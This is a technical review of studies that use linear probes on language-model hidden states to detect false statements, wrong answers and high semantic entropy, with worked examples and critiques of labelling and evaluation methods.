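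The failures on hard tasks are more difficult to interpret. Poulis and colleagues did not record whether the models could answer these questions. A small model that reads (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 once, without writing out any steps, may never compute whether it is true, leaving nothing for a probe to detect. The harder statements are also longer, and length alone could affect the probes. The models might also encode truth non-linearly or at tokens other than the last. Still, in all four models, the probes transferred well among the recall tasks and poorly to the harder factual ones.

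### Asking the model to judge the statement

In the tasks so far, the model only reads the statements. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. This changed the truth direction considerably, and for the recall tasks the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Probes trained on bare statements were less accurate on the new hidden states. Their accuracy fell sharply at some layers for F0 and F1, and by a wide margin across all layers for the counting tasks. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions.

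Control experiments suggest that the change in truth directions when a prompt asks for a judgement depends partly on the word "Answer". Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Keeping the question but removing "Answer" brought the directions back close to those for bare statements. Replacing the question with a nonsense phrase ("Green table running bright") but keeping "Answer:" shifted the directions again, though less than a real instruction did.

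The cue for an answer therefore seems to matter at least as much as the question. A plausible reason is that a probe at "Answer:" reads the model's state just before it answers, while at the end of a bare statement the text could continue in many ways. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

Unlike the nonsense phrase, the real instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to recall. Probes trained on one-step sums went from 0.96 to 1.0 on the recall tasks, and those trained on two-step sums, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in transfer from the counting tasks. Instructions did not make probes transfer well to the harder tasks in any model.

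### Clean labels and borrowed text

Written statements allow a controlled comparison. If a probe's classifications reverse on negated statements, the experimenter knows that the labels are right and that the main change is the word "not". But people must already agree on whether the statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could detect and get the same score on such data, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Better datasets can rule out some of these, but ruling out all of them would require true statements that few people believe or can verify, which experimenters cannot label with confidence. Using only two labels also leaves no category for statements about which the model has no information.

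They also illustrate why a probe's output need not be what the model believes. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and rely entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested their classifier on sentences that the model had written itself, rather than on text supplied to it. They gave OPT-6.7b a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and kept 245 factual sentences, which three people labelled as true or false with the help of web searches. The classifier, trained on all six topics of prewritten statements, was most accurate at layer 28, where it reached 63.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76. On the prewritten statements, layer 20 had been the best.

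The threshold was part of the problem, since the classifier predicted that about 70% of the sentences were true when only 48.6% were. Using 30% of the sentences to set a new threshold raised accuracy on the rest to 71.3%. The labels were also less reliable than before. All three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

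Even this test was easier than a real conversation, because the model produced each sentence separately. In a longer answer, the hidden state also reflects the correct and incorrect sentences that came before. Azaria and Mitchell suggest training the classifier on the change in the hidden state from the end of one sentence to the end of the next, but they did not try it.

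## Predicting whether the model's own answer is correct

Azaria and Mitchell's 245 model-written sentences were a side experiment, but later studies made the model's own output the main test. Users need a warning when an answer is probably wrong, and an accuracy probe comes closer to providing one than a truth probe does. However, the model's answers are harder to label correctly than a prepared list of statements, and a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the particular answer.

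### From questions to labelled answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) use the standard design in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They ask the model a question with a known answer, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and let it reply freely, for instance "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They label the reply correct or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, "Hartford", and leave out questions the model declines to answer. They then fit a linear probe that predicts the label from a hidden state the model computed while reading the question or writing the reply.

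Labels for whether a model's answers are correct apply only to that model, because another model may get different questions right. The share of correct answers depends on how good the model is, so the experimenter can't set it as they can with prepared statements. The model's wrong answers are also ones to which it gave a relatively high probability, whereas prepared false statements often contain a random wrong value.

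Scores can be much higher when the benchmark supplies the answers. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested probes for hallucination, meaning fluent but false output. The three chat models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were quantized to four bits per weight, which lets them run on a cheap graphics card. Each dataset had 400 items, about half of them true, and the probe used the hidden state at the last token of the supplied answer.

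| Dataset | True and false items | AUROC of linear probe, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, with one word changed to make them false | 0.998–1.000 |
| HaluEval | Correct answers to questions, paired with machine-written false ones | 0.997–0.998 |
| FEVER | Claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes | 0.921–0.960 |
| TruthfulQA | Correct answers, paired with plausible human errors | 0.904–0.915 |

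These scores come from the best of about 30 layers, each tested on only 80 items. The synthetic result probably has a simpler explanation than a near-perfect truth direction. The set's 200 true items draw on 78 facts, so each fact must appear two or three times on average. A random split would then put many of the same facts in both training and test, and a probe could succeed by remembering them.

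The HaluEval score also looks suspicious. The entropy of attention in the model's first layer (how widely the last token spreads its attention over the text) alone separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.87–0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant passage when the passage supports the answer. But a difference so early in the network could also come from something superficial, such as the length of the answers. FEVER and TruthfulQA are more informative, although the models didn't write those answers either.

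Detectors that sample several replies and measure their disagreement scored 0.43–0.54 in the same study. They do not use the supplied answer, so they inevitably score a question's true and false answers about the same. Aiersilan acknowledges that this result comes from the design and is not evidence that such detectors fail on a model's own answers.

### Where in the answer the signal sits

Most earlier accuracy probes used the last token of the reply or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues also tried the "exact answer" tokens, whose replacement would change whether the reply is correct ("Hartford" in the Connecticut example). They found these tokens automatically with a second prompt to a language model. The study covered ten datasets and four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families. The scores below are for Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, pronoun puzzles (Winobias) and mathematics.

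| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the whole reply | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The correctness signal is strong just after the question, fades as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer and partly recovers towards the end. If the model answers "Hartford" and then goes on to describe the city, the hidden state at the last token plausibly holds less information about whether the answer was right.

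The methods in the first two rows need no probe and use the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each next token. Restricting the logits to the exact answer, instead of the whole reply, also raises their TriviaQA score, from 0.63 to 0.75. The probe scores 0.85, so the fair estimate of what the hidden states add is 0.10, less than half the 0.22 gap to the usual whole-reply baseline. For Llama 3-8b-instruct on the same questions, the hidden states add only 0.04 (0.83 against 0.79).

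Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of errors. Probes on the hidden states of a single answer could identify questions to which the model gives many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.90 across the four models. They were much worse at identifying questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer (0.59–0.67). Probes trained to predict correctness on one dataset rarely outperformed the logits on another unless the two tasks required similar skills.

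### Probes that read only the question

On TriviaQA, the probe at the end of the question outperformed the one at the last token of the reply, even though it read the hidden state before the model had begun its reply. An accuracy probe must therefore detect, in part, whether the question is the sort the model gets right.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output on the model, called P(IK) for "probability that I know", to predict the share that were correct. In a 52-billion-parameter model, P(IK) separated questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. However, they fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so the result shows that a model can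 learn to predict its own success but leaves open whether the information was available in the hidden states beforehand.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters without changing them. They recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and took the difference between the mean hidden states for questions it got right and wrong. As a baseline, they trained a logistic regression on embeddings of the questions (vectors that summarise their meaning) from a separate OpenAI model. This baseline learns which questions a given model tends to get right, but has no access to that model's hidden states. They trained both methods only on TriviaQA.

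| Test set | Hidden-state direction | Text-embedding baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the baseline outperformed the hidden-state direction for five of the six models. A score of 0.8 there is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since a predictor that sees only the wording of the question can do as well. The evidence that hidden states add information comes from the other datasets, where the direction usually transferred better than the baseline, except on word problems, where neither method could predict whether the answer was correct.

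Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a genuine signal of the model's competence. They may be right, but their probe applies a difference-of-means classifier to hidden states, while the baseline applies logistic regression to text embeddings. A difference of means can transfer better than logistic regression, so the choice of classifier may explain some of the probe's advantage. Fitting a difference-of-means classifier to the text embeddings would help show how much of the advantage comes from the hidden states.

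The highest and lowest scores suggest that the direction could equally be called a confidence direction, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One wrong answer with a high score was a near miss, giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, and those questions had the lowest scores.

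A question-only probe gives each question one score, so it can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one when the model samples both for the same question. In the Mistral results above, moving the probe from the end of the question to the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.85, so the probe achieved most of its improvement over chance (0.5) before the answer began.

### Realistic errors and half-known questions

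If accuracy probes benefit from separating easy questions from hard ones, their scores should fall when every question is equally hard. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) report two experiments, one of which comes close to testing this. They used Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network and first closely reproduced that network's original results.

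Their first experiment kept the prepared statements but made the false ones more believable. For each true statement, they inserted every alternative value into the template and measured how probable each result was under the model. They then sampled a false statement from those about as probable as the true one or more so. They also dropped facts that the model seemed not to have learned. On the new statements, the classifier trained on the original ones averaged 74% accuracy across five topics at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, compared with 83% on the original test statements. Accuracy fell from 92% to 89% for cities and from 78% to 58% for animals, although only 116 animal sentences remained.

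In the second experiment, the models wrote the sentences themselves. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, had GPT-4o mini grade them, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. They trained the classifier on questions from all but one of the quiz websites in the dataset and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy was between 56% and 59%, depending on the model and layer, and adjusting the threshold did not help. They conclude that such probes are inadequate for realistic use.

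That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Keeping only half-known questions removes the easy and hopeless ones, on which a probe can score well without using information about the answer. Real users ask questions of all kinds, so a probe can legitimately benefit from differences in difficulty. Still, the result suggests that hidden states do a poor job of separating right from wrong answers to the *same* question. Some of the weakness may come from the classifier's use of the last token and from the models, which were already old in 2025.

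### Which features, and how many labels

Researchers have proposed many inputs for accuracy probes that are more elaborate than a single hidden state, but they usually introduced new datasets and labels at the same time, so it was hard to tell which change had helped. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input under the same conditions, using five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of trivia, science, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Each dataset had about 1,000 questions, with a fifth held out for testing. The table shows nine of the 19 inputs, all with linear probes.

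| Input to the probe | AUROC, average of all models and datasets |
|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer so far | 0.824 |
| Last token, last layer | 0.819 |
| Averaged hidden state of every layer, joined together | 0.809 |
| Ten highest next-token probabilities | 0.753 |
| Spread of the hidden states across layers, plus entropy | 0.756 |
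| Distance from the hidden states of correct answers | 0.648 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.583 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.528 |

The first three inputs are too close to rank with confidence, but they clearly do better than the engineered alternatives further down. Joining all the layers gave the probe dozens of times as many input values but didn't improve its results, perhaps because each dataset had only about 800 training examples. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved results for the weaker inputs but hardly changed them for raw hidden states.

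The methods ranked differently on calibration. The measure of spread across layers had the lowest calibration error, 0.154, compared with 0.227 for the averaged hidden states. It also generalized better when the training and test datasets differed.

For Qwen-3-8B, performance reached a useful level with 128 to 256 labelled answers and rose only modestly after that. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only direction performed robustly with 160 examples, and did as well with 2,560 as with the full set of 48,540. An organisation could therefore label enough of its own questions by hand in a day or two.

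The prompt also affects how well probes work, because it changes the text from which the hidden states come. Srey and colleagues asked models for the answer alone, for one sentence of reasoning before it, or for step-by-step reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, asking for one sentence usually gave the worst probes, even though the models answered no less accurately. Step-by-step reasoning recovered part of the loss, and its probes occasionally matched those trained on direct answers. In mathematics, however, reasoning improved both Gemma-3-12B's answers and the probes trained on them.

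Srey and colleagues suspect that a one-sentence explanation dilutes the average over tokens by adding formulaic words that carry little information about whether the answer is right. When they averaged over only the answer tokens, some hidden-state probes improved, as Orgad and colleagues' results would suggest. But several probability-based inputs became much worse, so dilution is at most part of the reason.

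### Bad labels and answer length

Every score so far depends on the marks being right. Many studies have marked answers by word overlap, often with ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It then combines the share of the answer that this covers (precision) with the share of the reference (recall):

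F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A common rule counts an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.3. If the reference is the single word "Hartford" and a correct answer has n words, precision is 1/n and recall is 1, so F1 is 2/(n + 1). The answer "Hartford" scores 1, but "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" has six words and scores 2/7, or 0.29, so it counts as wrong. The rule can also accept wrong answers. If the reference is "the Battle of Hastings", the answer "the Battle of Bosworth" shares three of its four words and scores 0.75.

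In the Hartford example, the label depends on length. A detector that only counted words would perfectly separate the answers marked correct from those marked wrong, even though all of them are correct. Random marking errors would pull a detector's AUROC towards 0.5. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that a bias shared by the detector and the labels shifts the AUROC consistently and can favour one method over another. Length is their main example, but they argue that any shared bias has this effect. For instance, a language model that marks answers might react to the same stylistic features as the detector being evaluated.

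In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much ROUGE labels distort the scores of detectors that need no training. On one set of questions, using the perplexity of Mistral-7B's answers to detect errors had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE labels, but only 0.584 when GPT-4o mini marked the answers. They report this as a drop of 45.9%, but they divide by the lower figure; the drop from the higher figure is 31%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC for perplexity barely changed (0.715 to 0.725), so the distortion depends heavily on how a model phrases its answers. They also found that simple statistics of answer length perform comparably to semantic entropy and other sophisticated detectors.

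In the same study, three people marked 200 answers. Agreement with them was 0.72 for the model judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. But Janiak and colleagues chose the sample to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so it exaggerates how often ROUGE fails in ordinary use. Srey and colleagues instead drew random samples of 100 answers per dataset. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

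| Agreement with a human marker | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | PopQA (rare entities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Model judge | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Word overlap is tolerable for some datasets and nearly useless for others. Srey and colleagues' probes reached the highest AUROC when trained on the judge's labels. That comparison somewhat favours the judge because they also used its labels as the ground truth for scoring, but its agreement with human markers also supports using its labels.

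Researchers can also test how well surface features alone predict an outcome. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a logistic regression on 200 word-frequency features of the question and answer, plus the length of each. The regression predicted whether the model would change its answer, and two related outcomes, with an AUROC of only 0.56–0.59. A probe that scores far above such a baseline on the same data is unlikely to depend only on length or vocabulary.

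### Longer answers, claim by claim

A biography of several hundred words usually contains both correct and incorrect claims, so researchers divide it into smaller units and label each one. According to Srey and colleagues' summary, Han and colleagues' *Simple Factuality Probes* (2025) found that simple probes on final hidden states can detect factual errors in long texts and generalise to biographies of other people and to text from other models. Obeso and colleagues (2025) label named entities, so a probe can flag an invented name or place while the model is still writing.

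Srey and colleagues asked Qwen-3-8B for short biographies and used a language model to split them into 822 claims, each with a single checkable fact. A second model compared the claims with reference texts and classified 33% as fully supported. A linear probe on the last hidden state had an AUROC of 0.65 when trained on 64 labelled claims, 0.72 with 128 and 0.78 with 256. Semantic entropy, computed from five sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.72 without any labels, and the entropy of the token probabilities had one of 0.67. In this setting, a probe needs more than a hundred labels to be worth training, and its AUROC was still rising at 256.

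The labels are also less reliable for claims than for short answers. The judge was told to mark a claim wrong if it was vague or if the reference text did not cover it, so the probe learned to predict "not fully supported", which is broader than "false". Label quality also depends on which model is the judge. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did well on short answers but accepted all of the roughly hundred claims about books in a validation sample, where its agreement with the human marker was no better than chance (a kappa of zero).

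### Recall or truth

Even with perfect labels, a probe trained to predict accuracy might instead detect whether the model is retrieving an answer or guessing. A model that has learned a fact retrieves a stored association between the subject and the answer, and otherwise it guesses. A probe that detects this difference would predict correctness fairly well, because guesses are usually wrong, but it would miss every wrong answer that the model retrieves as easily as a correct one.

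Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mostly show whether an answer draws on an association learned in training, not whether it is correct. In their example, Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago" in the training text. That association gives the right answer to "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and the wrong one to "Barack Obama was born in the city of". An answer about an obscure person may not draw on any association.

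To sort errors into these two kinds, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-word prediction changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing detectors separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.48–0.69.

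A single overall score can hide this difference. For any fixed detector, the AUROC against all errors is the average of its AUROCs against each kind, weighted by how common they are. Here 16% of errors are associated. Taking round values from the two ranges, 0.60 and 0.90, the overall score is

0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.85

This detector is barely better than chance on associated errors, which are one error in six, although it looks good overall. That share is higher for famous subjects. Among subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so 29% of the errors were associated.

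The sorting method contributes to the result. Associated errors are defined as errors that depend on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, so a detector that responds to this dependence is bound to miss them. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity for attention and offer separate evidence. Disturbing the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors. When they trained the model to refuse questions it got wrong and still answer the others correctly, it learned to refuse 82% of the questions with unassociated errors but only 33% of those with associated errors.

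The best evidence that accuracy probes detect more than familiarity with the subject comes from an earlier experiment by Orgad and colleagues. They sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. Familiarity cannot explain a good choice, because all 30 answers concern the same subject. This method improved accuracy on trivia, pronoun puzzles and mathematics. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question, including those where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one. A majority vote would fail on such questions, so the probe was using something other than the model's most frequent answer.

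This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that probes detect only whether the model knows the subject, but a probe could still be measuring how strongly each candidate answer is associated with the question. Servedio and colleagues' result of 56–59% on half-known questions also suggests that the difference between right and wrong answers to one question can be faint, at least at the last token. A more decisive test would sample both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, such as "Honolulu" and "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, and check which one a probe at the exact answer scores higher.

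## Predicting semantic entropy from a single answer

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, on the assumption that the answers will vary if the model is guessing. Computing it doesn't require answers marked as correct or incorrect, which accuracy probes need for training. It does take about ten answers per question, so researchers have trained probes to predict it from a single hidden state.

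### Sorting ten answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy because ordinary entropy counts two wordings of one answer as different outcomes. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, although the model now puts 0.9 of its probability on Paris. Semantic entropy adds the probabilities of the two wordings first, which gives 0.33.

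A second, smaller language model checks which answers share a meaning. It reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" on its own isn't a full claim. Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other, and a new answer needs to be compared with just one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers, and it was right for 92.7% on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

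If N is the number of sampled answers and n_k the number in group k, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

p_k = n_k / N

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

| Sizes of the groups among ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats.

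Several papers print a different formula. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) divides the counts by K, the number of groups, and *ShED-HD* (2025) reprints this formula. The groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers then get "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33, and the entropy is −1.02, which is impossible because entropy cannot be negative. Ten identical answers would score −23. Kossen and colleagues report positive averages, so the error is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in their code. Kuhn and colleagues' printed estimator gives every group equal weight, however rare, and would produce 1.34 for the same three groups.

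The best-known version of semantic entropy comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). Its main estimator weights each group of answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but simply counting the answers in each group performed about as well and also works when only the model's text is available. The tests covered six models and five datasets of trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for an accuracy probe on the model's final hidden state.

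The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a different one, depending only on the random seed. The sorting into groups can also exaggerate disagreement, because two answers share a group only if each entails the other. A model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The year alone does not entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

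### From entropies to a probe

Kossen and colleagues train a semantic entropy probe in five steps:

1. The model answers a question greedily, which means always choosing the most probable next token.
2. The experimenter stores one hidden state, either at the last token of the question or at the last token of the answer.
3. The model answers the same question ten more times with random sampling, and the experimenter computes the semantic entropy of those ten answers.
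4. A threshold turns the entropies of all the training questions into the labels "high" and "low".
5. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the stored hidden state.

Once the probe is trained, predicting semantic entropy for a new question takes only a weighted sum of the hidden state's values. Training doesn't require known answers, so any suitable questions can be used. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length ones.

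The threshold in step 4 is the cut that makes each group as tight as possible. For every candidate cut, the procedure takes the mean entropy on each side, adds up the squared distances from those means, and keeps the cut with the smallest total. Five questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.0 allow four cuts:

| Cut between | Mean of low group | Mean of high group | Total squared distance |
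|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.70 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 and 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 and 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.50 |

The best threshold for separating high from low semantic entropy lies between 0.9 and 1.6. A question whose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning therefore gets the same label as one whose ten answers all mean the same thing. The probe outputs a probability, which can recover some of the differences that the two labels hide. Kossen and colleagues also tried splitting the questions into two equal halves instead, which worked slightly worse, and early trials with graded labels brought no improvement.

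### How well a hidden state predicts the spread of answers

For short answers from four models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. Later layers generally gave better results. For sentence-length answers, the middle layers were more often the best, probably because a late hidden state in the middle of a sentence mostly concerns the next word.

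Probes at the last token of the question scored only slightly lower, so much of the information is present before the answer begins. This agrees with Orgad and colleagues' finding that a probe can identify the questions to which a model gives many different answers. A system could use such a probe to decline a question before generating any of the answer.

The BioASQ dataset of biomedical questions shows how such a score can mislead. The probes for Llama-2-7B did very well on it even in early layers, where a model has done little processing. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. The answer to a yes-or-no question has two possible meanings, so the entropy can hardly exceed 0.69, the value for a 5–5 split. Every such question would count as "low" with the threshold from the example above. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the form of the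 question, which Kossen and colleagues think is the likely explanation.

To test whether the probes rely on such cues, Kossen and colleagues changed the model's uncertainty while keeping the questions the same. TriviaQA supplies a passage with each question that makes the answer easy to find. They normally leave the passage out, but here they put it before the question and applied a probe trained without passages.

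| Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA | Without passage | With passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26% | 78% |
| Average semantic entropy | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| Probe's probability of high entropy | Mostly around 0.9 | Clearly lower |

A probe that used only a question's topic or form would not have changed its predictions, so the result is good evidence against such a shortcut. But the probe could still be responding to the presence of a passage, since every prompt with one is longer and laid out differently, and both differences could shift the hidden states whether or not the passage helps. Testing an irrelevant passage of the same length would show whether this is the case. The 26% is also hard to reconcile with the 64.8% that the paper lists elsewhere for the same model's short answers to TriviaQA.

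### The comparison with accuracy probes

Semantic entropy is useful mainly as a sign that an answer may be wrong. Kossen and colleagues therefore compared their probes with accuracy probes at detecting wrong answers, which only the accuracy probes had been trained to do. The two performed about equally in-distribution, with average differences ranging from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of semantic entropy probes. Semantic entropy probes performed better for every model on datasets not used in training.

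| Model and answer length | Lead over accuracy probes on new datasets (AUROC points) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3-3.8B, short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

Even so, they remained below full semantic entropy and other methods that sample ten answers.

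The paper describes the new-dataset test in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, Kossen and colleagues train each probe on one dataset and test it on the others. According to the caption to the layer-by-layer curves, they train each probe on all the datasets except the test one. The appendix supports the main text's account for the tables and bar charts, where the score for a test dataset is the mean over all probes trained on other datasets. The leads of 2.2 to 10.5 points are therefore for transfer from a single dataset. This is a hard test for an accuracy probe, which might have discarded cues that work in only one dataset if it had trained on three varied ones.

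Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the entropy probes' lead over accuracy probes. The first is that hidden states may represent semantic entropy more directly than correctness, because entropy is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world and on noisy marking. Their finding that entropy probes predict entropy with a higher AUROC than accuracy probes predict accuracy supports this. The second is that accuracy probes may learn which topics in the training dataset the model is good at, which would help little on another dataset.

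The marking method may matter more than *Semantic Entropy Probes* suggests. Short answers were marked by word overlap and sentence-length answers by GPT-4, and semantic entropy probes had smaller leads over accuracy probes in the sentence-length tests. Semantic entropy probes never see the word-overlap marks in training, so they cannot learn the biases in those marks, as accuracy probes could. This is only a possible explanation, because the two groups of tests also differ in models and answer length. BioASQ also complicates the comparison, because the lead in the short-answer tests was particularly large there. A model has a better chance of guessing a yes-or-no question correctly, so a probe that treats such questions as "low entropy" would predict correctness better on this dataset for a reason unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

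### Errors that every sample repeats

A semantic entropy probe cannot be expected to find errors that semantic entropy itself misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the answer were correct. Farquhar acknowledged this limitation to the University of Oxford (2024) when the *Nature* paper appeared: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

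Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all share its meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They counted both kinds in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which sampling cannot reveal, therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger.

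They then tested several detectors on four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight model-dataset pairs.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
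| Accuracy probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Accuracy probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The first row follows almost directly from the definition. If all self-consistent errors have zero entropy, they tie with the correct answers whose samples all agree and get lower uncertainty scores than the other correct answers. Ties count as half in the AUROC, so if 90% of correct answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, close to what Tan and colleagues found in most cases.

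The results for accuracy probes are more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee that these probes will do poorly. The probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear probes, also did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance. Hidden states thus contain some information about correctness that doesn't show in the spread of answers. Tan and colleagues didn't test semantic entropy probes. But the training data for such a probe labels both self-consistent errors and consistent correct answers "low", so the better the probe learns its task, the less it should distinguish the two.

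The method in the last row relies on models rarely sharing these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, fitted another probe to the second model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. Some of the gain probably comes from having a more capable model check the answer. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best weighting gave no weight to the probe on the smaller model's hidden states.

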